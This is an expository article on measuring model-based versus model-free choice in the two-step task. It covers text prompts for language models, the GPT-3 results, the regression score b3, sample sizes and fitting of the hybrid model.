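# Model-based and model-free reasoning in large language models: how it is measured and what changes it

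## What model-based and model-free mean, and the game that separates them

Model-based and model-free are terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward which actions to take. A model-based agent chooses actions using its knowledge of which states they lead to and what those states are worth. A model-free agent chooses actions by how much reward each has brought in the past, without using knowledge of where they lead. Psychologists use the two terms to describe planning and habit in people and animals, and since 2022 researchers have also applied them to large language models. The "model" in "model-based" is the agent's knowledge of its surroundings, not the language model.

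*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) introduces the distinction with the example of a drive to work. A model-based driver knows that a left turn at a certain intersection leads to Cedar Street, and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to the office. A model-free driver knows only that turning left there has been good. On most mornings both turn left, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. If roadworks close Cedar Street and both drivers hear about it before leaving, the model-based driver takes another route that same day, while the model-free driver keeps turning left until enough bad mornings have weakened the habit. Model-based control is more flexible, but Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* that it requires a good deal of computation, while model-free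 control requires very little.

### Stored values and computed values

In reinforcement learning the value of an action is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking it. A model-free agent keeps a stored number for each action and corrects it after each outcome. The correction depends on the prediction error, which is the difference between what the agent got and what it expected:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

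The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one outcome changes an action's stored value. If an action has a stored value of 0.5 and yields a reward of 1, and α is 0.4, its value rises to 0.7. When an action leads to another choice instead of straight to a reward, the agent also counts the stored value of what it can do next, so value passes backwards along a chain of actions. To choose, the agent looks up the stored values and picks an action with a high one.

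A model-based agent works out the value of a first action at the moment of choice. It takes each state that the action might lead to, multiplies the chance of getting there by the value of the best thing to do there, and adds up the results:

value of action = sum over next states of (chance of reaching the state × value of the best action in it)

If the agent learns that a state has become worthless, it lowers the value of every action that leads there the next time it calculates values, without having to try those actions again.

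The boundary between the two is less sharp than the formulas suggest. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, say they are probably two ends of a spectrum. Morris and Cushman point out that Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, looks ahead a little, because its update rule uses the values of the actions available in the next state. They still class it as model-free because it doesn't represent which state each action leads to and doesn't plan when it chooses.

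### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game in which model-based and model-free choosing lead to different behaviour. In each round, the player chooses between two options, and chance then moves the player to one of two places. Each option leads to its usual place 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other place 30% of the time (a rare transition). The player then chooses between two further options and receives either money or nothing.

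The 70/30 transition odds stay fixed while the reward odds drift. Each of the four second-stage options had its own chance of giving a reward, and after every round the program changed each chance by a small random amount, keeping it between 25% and 75%. This drift stops players from settling on one answer and gives a planner a reason to keep planning. Participants knew in advance that the reward odds would change and the transition odds would not. They also knew that each first-stage option led mostly to one place, but they had to find out which. Details vary between versions of the game; Morris and Cushman describe one with 80/20 transitions.

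Model-based and model-free players respond differently to a reward after a rare transition. Suppose first-stage option A usually leads to the pink place and option B to the blue one. A player picks A, lands at blue instead, chooses an option there and wins. All values were 0.5 before the round, and the learning rate is 0.4.

A model-free player credits the win to A. In the simplest form of the algorithm, where the final reward counts in full towards the first choice, A rises to 0.7 and B remains at 0.5, so the player stays with A. A model-based player credits the win to the option at blue, which is now worth 0.7. It then uses the probability of reaching blue from each first choice to value A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so it switches to B.

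A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect. The model-free player becomes less likely to choose A again. The model-based player now finds blue less attractive (provided that the option that failed had been the best one there), and since B usually leads to blue, it has a reason to stay with A.

| Previous round | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stay | stay |
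| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | stay | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | stay |

Researchers therefore compare the stay probability, the chance that a player repeats the previous round's first-stage choice, across these four situations. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) explain in *Active inference and the two-step task* that the two algorithms do not differ in their second-stage choices, because no further transition lies ahead. Most first-stage choices also do little to distinguish the two players, who favor opposite choices only after a rare transition, which occurs in about three rounds in ten.

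### What people did

Daw and colleagues had 17 adults play 201 rounds each in a brain scanner, and their choices showed signs of both strategies. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first-stage choice, whichever kind of transition preceded the reward, as model-free choice predicts. The effect of reward also depended on the transition, as model-based choice predicts. Both effects were far beyond what chance would produce, but they varied between people. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 and the dependence on transition in 10, with 7 people showing both. People also tended to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome.

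The researchers fitted a model that blends the two kinds of value. The median share of model-based value was 39%, and the middle half of the participants lay between 29% and 59%. The usual summary is that people mix the two strategies, though later researchers dispute this. Gijsen and colleagues note that fitting the standard blended model may lead researchers to misidentify either strategy as the other.

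The brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected reward, reflected both model-based and model-free value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Theory had assigned this region to model-free learning. So even in people, two patterns that an analyst can separate did not correspond to two separate systems in the brain.

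Psychologists still use the task. Dück and colleagues gave a version of it to 236 people, then asked them several times a day for a week about their desires and whether they had given in to them. On its own, neither the share of model-based value in a person's choices nor the corresponding brain signals predicted how often that person gave in. A score from the game should therefore not be treated as a measure of planning in general.

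### A language model as the player

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the task to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as a story. A spaceship can fly to planet X or planet Y and reaches the chosen planet with a probability of 0.7. Each planet has two aliens who trade in what may turn out to be treasure or junk. The story went into the prompt, which is the model's input text. After every choice, a program added the choice and its result to the prompt and asked for the next choice.

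GPT-3's weights, the numbers in the network that training had set, stayed the same throughout the game. It could therefore learn about the planets only by in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the text in the prompt. Binz and Schulz set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word, to 0. At that setting a language model should always give its most probable answer, but in practice it may not. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, put each decision to their models 150 times at temperature 0 and found that the answers were not fully deterministic.

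In the textbook account, a model-free agent needs stored action values because it has no other record of past rewards. A language model has the whole record in its context in every round. It could repeat the most recently rewarded choice, or recount the wins in the text each time, without storing action values. Its behaviour would still be model-free in the sense that matters here, because it would depend on the rewards that had followed an action and not on where the action leads.

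Limited working memory is the usual explanation for why people fall back on habit. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people hold only about three or four items in working memory, and that overloading it makes their play in the two-step task less model-based. A language model's prompt has no comparable limit, and earlier rounds do not fade from it, so a shortage of memory is an unlikely reason for a language model to play in a model-free way.

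### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a language model "model-based" can mean that its choices show the model-based pattern, that it follows a look-ahead strategy, or that its network contains a model of the task. Each claim needs different evidence, so a study can support one without supporting the others.

The claim that the choices show the pattern is about behaviour, and anyone with the record of the game can check it. Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice after finding treasure through a rare transition, and more likely to repeat it after finding junk that way. This matches the model-based half of the table above, at least for GPT-3 and this wording of the story. Any score computed from choices alone also describes behaviour.

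Binz and Schulz concluded from this pattern that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach, meaning that it combines where an action leads with what it would find there, and chooses accordingly. The pattern is a reason to suspect such a strategy but doesn't prove it, because different strategies can produce the same pattern. Morris and Cushman give an example of the opposite case from the human literature. Suppose a planner chooses both moves of a round in advance and ignores the place it passes through. After a win, it will tend to repeat both moves whatever the transition was, so in the original game it will look model-free. GPT-3 was also given three short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. It gave that answer every time, and Binz and Schulz themselves noted that this fit poorly with the idea of a deliberate reasoner.

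Da Pelo and colleagues raise the same objection against Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychological experiments. They argue that accurately imitating human choices is not evidence of human mechanisms. To support this, they gave five other language models a description of the task's reward structure, without training them on the human data, and report that these models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did. The experiment is weaker than the argument because the comparison is approximate, since they had to estimate the other models' probabilities by repeated sampling, and because all the systems are language models. The result is therefore better evidence that the special training was unnecessary than that different mechanisms were at work.

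*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models a standard scheme from cognitive science, which the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The scheme distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical realisation of that algorithm. A look-ahead strategy is an algorithm, and choices are indirect evidence for it. Ku and colleagues also caution that a language model may fail a test because of how the question is phrased, so the absence of the pattern does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

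The claim that the network holds a model of the task is about how it produces its choices, so testing the claim requires examining the network's internal activity. For the claim to be true, that activity would have to represent which option leads where, and the choices would have to depend on that representation. Da Pelo and colleagues deny that Centaur has any explicit representation of this kind, but they infer this from its general architecture, not from measurements of its activity.

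In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simplified two-step game. They found a signal in the network that correlated with the prediction error of a Q-learning agent (0.58), and the model played worse when they switched the signal off. So a language model with fixed weights can compute something like a prediction error from the text alone. But this kind of prediction error is what a model-free learner learns from. The transitions in their main game were also deterministic, so it couldn't include a reward after a rare transition, the case that distinguishes model-based from model-free learning.

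## Writing the task as text

Psychologists designed the two-step task for people who look at pictures and press keys. A language model needs the whole task in words, and the wording affects what the task measures. Binz and Schulz wrote the first text version discussed here, for GPT-3. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reused it when testing 35 language models on seven psychological experiments, and includes an example of the prompt.

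### One round, step by step

A program runs the game. Before the first round it draws, for each of the four aliens, a chance of handing over treasure that lies between 0.25 and 0.75. It then writes a prompt with short instructions, one line for each past round, and a sentence for the model to finish. In a shortened imitation, the prompt for the fourth round looks like this:

> You fly from planet to planet looking for treasure. On each planet you can trade with one of two aliens. How often an alien has treasure changes over time. Collect as much as you can.
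>
> Three days ago you took the ship to planet X, landed on planet X, traded with alien D and got junk.
>
> Two days ago you took the ship to planet Y, landed on planet Y, traded with alien K and got junk.
>
> Yesterday you took the ship to planet Y, landed on planet X, traded with alien F and got treasure.
>
> Today you take the ship to planet

The model adds X or Y to the prompt. The program then draws the planet where the ship lands, at the usual 70/30 odds, adds it to the prompt and asks the model to choose one of the two aliens there. After the model names one, the program draws treasure or junk according to that alien's current probability of giving treasure, shifts the probabilities for all four aliens slightly, and records the round as a new line. The next prompt includes the whole history.

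Yesterday's line in the example is informative because it records a reward after a rare transition. A model-free player would take the ship to Y again, while a model-based player would pick X, where alien F lives.

Each session lasts 20 rounds and starts with an empty history. The model gives two answers per round, or 40 per session, so it gave 8,000 answers over the 200 sessions that Binz and Schulz ran.

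### Transition odds and ship names

In the instructions they printed, Coda-Forno and colleagues tell the model that the aliens' chances change, but not that ships can land on the wrong planet, that the odds are 70/30, or that those odds stay fixed. The model can infer these things only from the history. Human players usually get more information. Daw and colleagues' participants knew that the odds were fixed, and Dück and colleagues' participants knew that chance played a part in where a ship landed.

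If the prompt omits the odds, the model must both learn and use them, so model-free play may reflect a failure at either step. Stating the odds rules out a failure to learn them, but the game then tests only whether the model uses knowledge that the researcher has supplied. Comparing results from both wordings would separate the two failures and take little extra work.

The ship names are a bigger problem. A ship "to planet Y" is named after its usual destination, so a reader of this prompt starts out knowing the routes that Daw and colleagues' players had to discover. The reader only has to learn how often a ship misses its planet and how rewarding each alien is. Binz and Schulz took their result to indicate that GPT-3 can learn a model of its environment, but the prompt had already supplied most of what there was to learn about the routes. The names also allow a high score without planning,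 since a player can pick whichever planet's name last appeared next to "treasure".

A researcher can avoid this by giving the ships names unrelated to the planets, such as the red ship and the green ship, and by randomly choosing for each session which ship usually goes to which planet. This makes the game harder to learn. After three flights on the same ship, there is a 22% chance that most of them ended at the unusual planet, in which case the model would start with the wrong idea of the ship's usual route. Researchers who use neutral names therefore need to run longer sessions or state the routes in the instructions.

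### One-word answers

The prompt ends just before the letter, so the model writes its choice next, and a program can read that letter without interpreting an explanation. When Coda-Forno and colleagues let models reason before answering, they needed extra engineering to process the output. They limited that part of their study to five models, partly because smaller ones may write erratically when allowed to reason.

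The drawback is that the model cannot work through the problem in writing. To plan, it must compare the aliens on both planets, weigh them by the odds of reaching each planet, and choose an answer before it writes anything.

Results from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, also suggest how much this can matter. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave such puzzles to a later GPT-3 model, which gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. When they added a suggestion to use algebra, the model wrote out its reasoning every time. Tempting answers dropped to 29% and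 correct ones rose to 28%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. So writing out the steps changed the kind of error more than it reduced the number of errors. The researchers also found that asking ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer can make them worse at the puzzles.

A result on the two-step task that comes from one-word answers applies only to that format. It may underrate a model that plans well when it can write first, so anyone reporting a score should state the answer format.

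At temperature 0, a model that gives planet Y a 51% probability should pick Y just as it would if the probability were 99%, so a reward that lowers the probability from 90% to 60% doesn't change the choice. In a different experiment, with gambles, Binz and Schulz used GPT-3's choice probabilities instead of its most likely answer. Such probabilities would also give more information per round in the two-step task, if the provider makes them available.

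### Length and number of sessions

Text versions of the task have far fewer rounds than the games that people play. People played 125 rounds in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, which compared the original task with a redesigned one, and 500 in the study by Dück and colleagues.

| Study | Players | Rounds per session | Sessions | Common transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | people | 201 | 17 | 70% |
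| *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (original task) | people | 125 | 207 | 70% |
| Dück and colleagues | people | 500, after 25 for practice | 236 | 80% |
| Binz and Schulz | GPT-3 | 20 | 200 | 70% |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | language models | 20 | 100 per model | 70% |

Sessions are short partly because models can take in only a limited amount of text. Coda-Forno and colleagues cited this limit when they shortened another of their games from 400 rounds to about 80. Some of their models could hold only about 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each line of history in the two-step prompt has about 20 words, so 500 rounds would take about 10,000 words. That was too much for many models of 2023, though Claude 2, also in their study, could hold about 100,000 tokens.

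The other obstacle is the amount of text the model has to read, because the program resends the whole history every round. For its first-stage choices, the model reads 190 lines of history over 20 rounds and 124,750 over 500 rounds, so a session 25 times as long requires about 650 times as much reading.

Although the sessions were short, Binz and Schulz collected 4,000 rounds from GPT-3, somewhat more than the 3,417 that Daw and colleagues collected from all their participants together. But all of GPT-3's rounds came from the first 20 of a game. That allows an average of five trades with each of the four aliens, which is little to judge an alien by, and the slowly drifting odds hardly have time to change. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-3 would play in round 100, when a person may have worked out the game or settled into a habit.

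A single short session provides far too little data to measure stay probabilities reliably. It contains 19 pairs of consecutive rounds, of which about six follow a rare transition and only about three follow a rare transition with treasure. Researchers therefore pool many sessions, and the number they pool affects which effects they can detect. The weaker of Binz and Schulz's two effects had a test statistic of 2.33 with 200 sessions. With 100 sessions and an effect of the same size, it would have been about 1.65, below the usual threshold of about 2.

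Running more sessions does not add participants, however. At temperature 0, nearly all the variation between sessions comes from the game's random draws, and the model's first choice should be almost the same every time. Binz and Schulz ask whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many, since it is a single model trained to imitate text by many people, and they leave the question open. Counting it as one is statistically safer. Two hundred sessions can then support a claim about GPT-3 with this prompt, but a claim about language models in general requires testing many models.

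### Order and labels

The printed prompt offers planet X before planet Y and alien J before alien K. If the order never changes, a preference for the first option, or for a certain letter, is hard to separate from what the model has learned. A model that always prefers X will stay with X after every outcome, which leaves few switches to analyse. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* randomised the positions of the two spaceships in each round of its redesigned task. Coda-Forno and colleagues drew the letters for their slot machines at random to avoid a bias towards particular letters. The same precautions would be easy to take here.

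GPT-3 was sensitive to such details in another game with two slot machines, which Binz and Schulz worded in 12 ways. It earned significantly more when the machines were called 1 and 2 than when they were called F and J, and more when it played for dollars than for coins. When the story was about investments and the letters stayed the same, it leaned more towards the option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggest that a financial setting encourages caution.

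Their preprint had given a different explanation for GPT-3's general tendency to repeat options. A model trained to predict the next word learns that a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. In the two-step task, this tendency would raise the stay probability in all four situations, regardless of what the model had inferred about the planets.

### What GPT-3 did

Binz and Schulz used Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered in 2022. The evidence for a model-based pattern in its choices comes from two comparisons. After finding treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to choose the same ship again if the transition had been rare rather than common (t(1982) = −6.16, p < 0.001), and after finding junk it was more likely to do so (t(1814) = 2.33, p = 0.01). Here t is the difference divided by its margin of uncertainty, and p is the probability of a difference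 at least that large arising by chance alone.

Binz and Schulz describe these results as a decrease and an increase in staying without naming the comparison, but it can be inferred from the sample sizes. The number in brackets after t is the number of rounds minus two, so the first test used 1,984 rounds and the second 1,816. The total is 3,800, or 200 sessions times 19 pairs of consecutive rounds. Rare transitions alone would have supplied only about 1,140 of these. The first test must therefore have compared rare transitions with common ones across every round that ended in treasure, and the second must have done the same for every round that ended in junk.

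The comparison is sensible because a purely model-free player should show no difference in either test. But a player who mixes the two strategies, as people seem to, would show the same two differences as a purely model-based player. Finding a model-free share would also require checking whether reward made GPT-3 more likely to stay overall, which neither test does. The results support some model-based influence on GPT-3's choices but don't show how large it is.

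The 2023 journal version replaced the t-tests with chi-square tests, which suit yes-or-no outcomes better, and added a second story. The new story cast GPT-3 as a musician who travels between mountains on a magic carpet and plays for one of two genies, who may pay a gold coin. The odds were the same as in the first story.

| Story | Outcome of previous round | Rounds | Chi-square | p | Largest possible gap in staying |
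|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | treasure | 1,984 | 36.53 | < 0.001 | 15 points |
| Spaceships | junk | 1,816 | 5.17 | 0.023 | 6 points |
| Magic carpet | coin | 1,974 | 20.30 | < 0.001 | 11 points |
| Magic carpet | no coin | 1,826 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 3 points |

The last column follows from the others by arithmetic. If s is the overall share of stays and 30% of transitions were rare, then

gap between rare and common = √(chi-square / rounds) × √(s × (1 − s)) / √(0.3 × 0.7)

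The gap is largest when s is one half, so even the strongest effect was a difference of at most about 15 percentage points. The tests also treat all rounds as independent, although rounds from the same session share a history, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values indicate. This matters little for the effect of treasure but a good deal for that of junk, which was weak in the first story and indistinguishable from zero in the second.

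A weak effect of junk is consistent with planning. Suppose all aliens start with a value of 0.5 and one delivers junk. The other alien on that planet is still worth 0.5, so the planet's best option is unchanged and a planner has no new reason to prefer either ship. In a 20-round session with many barely tried aliens, this will happen often. But the weak effect is also consistent with a player that merely follows the word "treasure" through the text, so it is not enough to distinguish that player from a planner.

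GPT-3 found treasure in 52% of the 3,800 rounds, while random choices would find it in about 50%. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that model-based and model-free players earn the same on average in this game, so a low yield does not indicate poor planning.

### How far the result carries

Binz and Schulz warned in their preprint that a different wording might change GPT-3's behaviour. Its answers to a well-known puzzle about which of four cards to turn over support this concern. GPT-3 answered correctly when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but incorrectly when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. The magic-carpet story partly addresses the concern for the two-step task, since the larger effect persisted with that wording. However, the story is only one alternative, and Binz and Schulz did not report varying the labels or the order of the options in this task.

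Changing the story seems to do little harm when a language model is predicting people's choices rather than making its own. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports a test of this with Centaur, a language model trained on human choices. The training data included the spaceship story but not the magic carpet story. Centaur still predicted people's choices in the magic carpet version better than the same language model without that training, and better than a standard cognitive model. The test measured how well predictions transfer to a new story, so GPT-3's own choices could still depend on the story.

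The preprint also includes the caveat that classic psychological tasks may be too easy, in which case success would reflect the task more than GPT-3's abilities. The ship names lend some support to this caveat, because they reveal the part of the game that people have to discover.

Two other results from the same study make it harder to see GPT-3 as a general planner. First, it failed the three trick puzzles, which came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. When Binz and Schulz altered the first puzzle so that the bat cost a dollar more than "the bat", GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. Its answers were only a word or a sentence long, which may partly explain the failure. The second result came from a test of causal reasoning, in which GPT-3 read about 20 wine casks containing various substances and was told which substances caused which. In one condition, substance A produced both B and C. In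 the other, B produced A, which produced C. Adding B by hand should make C more likely only in the second condition, but GPT-3 made identical predictions in both. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 this test to see whether it could use a model of its surroundings for more complex inferences, and they concluded that it had not taken the causal information into account.

GPT-3 is also a 2022 model, so its results are weak evidence about its successors. Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT, released within a year of these experiments, no longer made intuitive errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

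## Turning choices into a score

Binz and Schulz tested for the model-based pattern with two comparisons, one on rounds that ended in treasure and one on rounds that ended in junk. For CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues combined the two comparisons into a single number, which they call model-basedness. This makes it easy to rank models, but the number depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation, and very different players can get the same score.

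### The regression

Every pair of consecutive rounds supplies one data point. It records whether the player repeated its first-stage choice, whether the earlier round brought a reward, and whether the earlier transition was common, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A regression then finds the coefficients that best predict staying:

stay = b0 + b1 × reward + b2 × common + b3 × (reward × common)

The coefficient b3 is the interaction between reward and transition. It measures how much more a reward encourages staying after a common transition than after a rare one, and Coda-Forno and colleagues report it as model-basedness. Since the equation has four coefficients and only four situations to predict, a linear fit reproduces the four stay probabilities exactly, and b3 follows by subtraction:

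b3 = (rewarded common − rewarded rare) − (unrewarded common − unrewarded rare)

A model-based player with the stay probabilities in the first row below scores (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.8. The model-free player scores 0 because both brackets are zero. The mixed player scores (0.85 − 0.65) − (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.4.

| Player | Rewarded, common | Rewarded, rare | Unrewarded, common | Unrewarded, rare | b3 |
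|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Model-free | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Always picks planet X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two rows show that a score of 0 doesn't identify a model-free player, because a language model that ignores the game gets the same score as one that learns from every reward but never plans. To tell them apart, an analyst also needs to know whether reward makes staying more likely overall. With 0/1 coding, the coefficient b1 gives the effect of reward after rare transitions only. For the mixed player, reward raises the probability of staying by 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 after rare transitions and by 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 after common ones, an average of 0.25. Publishing all four stay probabilities alongside b3 lets readers calculate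 the overall effect themselves.

High scores also need careful interpretation, because some strategies produce the same interaction without any planning. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean twice as much planning as 0.4. In principle b3 can reach 2, if a player always stays in two of the situations and always switches in the other two. A real planner scores well below 2 because it remembers more than one round. If an alien on planet Y has delivered treasure for ten rounds, the planner will not go elsewhere after one piece of junk. A planner that chooses more erratically also scores lower, although it plans just as much.

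In the spaceship story, GPT-3's two gaps in staying add up to a b3 of at most about 0.21, a quarter of the model-based player's score in the table.

### How coding changes the number

Some analysts code reward and common transitions as 1, and their opposites as −1. The interaction term is then 1 in two of the situations and −1 in the other two, and its coefficient is a quarter of the earlier one. For the model-based player:

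b3 = (0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.2

The player, its choices and the statistical significance are all unchanged, because the margin of error also shrinks to a quarter. But a reader who compares this 0.2 with someone else's 0.8 will wrongly conclude that the players differ. Coda-Forno and colleagues say only that the transition variable is binary and that the calculation is a regression, without specifying whether it is linear or logistic. Anyone comparing raw scores with theirs would need to take these settings from their public code.

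Choosing between linear and logistic regression changes more than the units of the score. Daw and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of staying, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p. On this scale the model-based player scores 3.58 and the mixed player 1.93.

The two scales can disagree about players who tend to repeat their choices, as language models often do. Suppose the model-based player develops this tendency, and it adds 2 to the player's log-odds of staying in every situation. Its stay probabilities rise from 0.80 and 0.40 to 0.97 and 0.83. The logistic score is still 3.58, but the linear score falls from 0.8 to 0.27 because the gap between the probabilities shrinks as they approach 1. An analyst using the linear score could mistake this repetition for a lack of planning.

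Logistic regression has its own weakness, which matters for models run at temperature 0, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did. If a model always stays or always switches in one of the four situations, the log-odds there are infinite and no finite coefficient fits best. The software may then stop with a warning or return an enormous coefficient with an even larger margin of error. This can happen by chance in small samples. A 20-round session contains only about three rewards after rare transitions, and a player who stays with probability 0.4 will either stay after all three or switch after all three 28% of the time.

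Pooling sessions solves the problem when it arises by chance. If the model really does always stay, the analyst can use the linear version, which handles probabilities of 0 and 1, or add a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. Daw and colleagues fitted all their participants together, letting the coefficients vary from person to person around a group average. This makes the estimates more stable for individuals with little data. An analyst studying one language model could treat sessions the same way.

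### How many sessions a score needs

The margin of error on b3 depends on how many rounds fall into each of the four situations. If rounds are independent, the variance of an observed stay probability is p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of rounds in that situation. The four variances add up. Setting p to 0.5, which gives the largest variance, the standard error is:

standard error of b3 = √(0.25/n1 + 0.25/n2 + 0.25/n3 + 0.25/n4)

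A single session of 25 rounds has 24 pairs of consecutive rounds, of which about 7 follow a rare transition. If half of all rounds bring a reward, each of the two situations with a rare transition has about 3.6 cases, each of the two with a common transition has about 8.4, and the standard error of the score is about 0.45. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 0.8 would have an interval from about −0.1 to 1.7, which is too wide to distinguish the model-based player in the table from the model-free one.

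CogBench's default of 100 sessions of 20 rounds gives 1,900 pairs. Each rare situation has about 285 of them and each common one about 665, which brings the standard error down to about 0.05. A score of 0.4 then has an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5. For the 70/30 game, the formula simplifies to about 2.18 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many sessions. Rare transitions contribute 70% of the variance, although they make up 30% of the rounds.

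This is precise enough to separate a strong planner from a model-free player. Comparing two models, or two prompts for the same model, is harder because both scores have errors. With 100 sessions each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 would require nearly 400 sessions for each model or prompt.

These figures are approximate because rounds within a session are not independent, as with the tests on GPT-3. Resampling whole sessions is safer because it does not assume that they are. The analyst draws 100 sessions at random from the 100 available, with replacement, calculates b3, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of the b3 values estimates the standard error.

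### Fitting a model of choice

The regression uses only the previous round, although both kinds of player learn from the whole history. The main alternative, called the hybrid model, describes how a player with both strategies would choose. Researchers fit it by finding the settings that best reproduce the actual choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a simple version with three settings: a learning rate α, a consistency parameter β, and the mixing weight w. This version works in four steps.

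First comes the model-free update. After each round, the model applies the usual update rule to the stored value of the chosen alien, then moves the stored value of the chosen ship towards the result:

new ship value = old ship value + α × (new alien value − old ship value)

In the earlier example, ship A makes a rare trip to the blue planet and the player wins there. If all values start at 0.5 and α is 0.4, the alien's value rises to 0.7 and ship A's to 0.58, while ship B's stays at 0.5.

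Second, the model computes each ship's look-ahead value, as a model-based player does. In the example, the value is 0.56 for ship A and 0.64 for ship B.

Third, it mixes the two values of each ship:

mixed value = w × look-ahead value + (1 − w) × stored value

Fourth, a formula called softmax turns the mixed values into a probability of choosing each ship:

probability of A = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

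When β is 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more and more reliably. With β at 5, close to the median that Daw and colleagues found for first-stage choices, the example gives these results:

| w | Mixed value of A | Mixed value of B | Probability of staying with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model-free) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 50% |
| 1 (model-based) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 40% |

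To estimate the settings, a program calculates how probable each choice in the game's record was for given values of α, β and w. It then searches for the values that make the whole record most probable. If a language model starts each session with an empty history, the program must also reset the stored values each time.

Many researchers use versions with more settings. Daw and colleagues used seven, including separate learning rates for the two stages and a tendency to repeat the last choice. Another, λ, controls how much of the final reward passes directly to the first choice. In the example, the stored value of ship A would end at 0.5 with λ at 0 and 0.7 with λ at 1. So the predictions for a "model-free" player depend on which version the analyst chooses, and the fitted w can change with it.

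### What w adds, and when it cannot be estimated

The mixing weight w measures planning separately from erratic choice, while b3 is affected by both. A planner that chooses erratically gets a low b3, but in the hybrid model it can have a high w and a low β. Longer versions of the model add a separate parameter for the habit of repeating choices. The analyst can also compare the hybrid model with a purely model-based and a purely model-free one to see whether a mixture is needed to explain the data.

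That comparison can contradict the regression. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, by Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman, found a clear interaction between reward and transition in 197 people who played the original game (t = 5.38). The researchers then compared fitted models using two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra settings. The hybrid model scored better on one, and the purely model-free model scored better on the other, which has a heavier penalty. They kept the hybrid model for consistency with earlier work. The median w was 0.27, and the middle half of the participants ranged from 0 to 0.66.

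Even the hybrid model leaves out much of what people do. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to write and revise models of human choices in the two-step task, starting from data on 548 people. On participants set aside for testing, the hybrid model scored 255 and the purely model-free model scored 258, where lower is better. The new models averaged about 221, whichever of these two the search started from. Adding planning to the model-free model therefore improved the score much less than the language model's changes did. A w of 0.4 is the best value within the hybrid model, which may describe the player poorly, especially if the player is a language model.

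Some records contain too little information to estimate w at all. It affects choices only through the difference between the two ships, which is:

β × [w × (look-ahead difference) + (1 − w) × (stored difference)]

If β is close to 0, the expression is close to 0 whatever w is, so a random player has no meaningful w. w also has no effect in rounds where the two strategies favour the same ship by the same margin, which are common in a record with few rare transitions. If a language model always picks planet X, the program can't estimate w, because a strong habit of repetition explains every choice.

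Play at temperature 0 makes w harder to estimate. If a player always takes the ship with the higher mixed value, each choice shows which ship was ahead but not by how much. In the example, staying with A would show only that w is below 0.5, and switching to B would show only that it is above 0.5. Many rounds with different histories narrow the range, but it may still be wide after 20 rounds.

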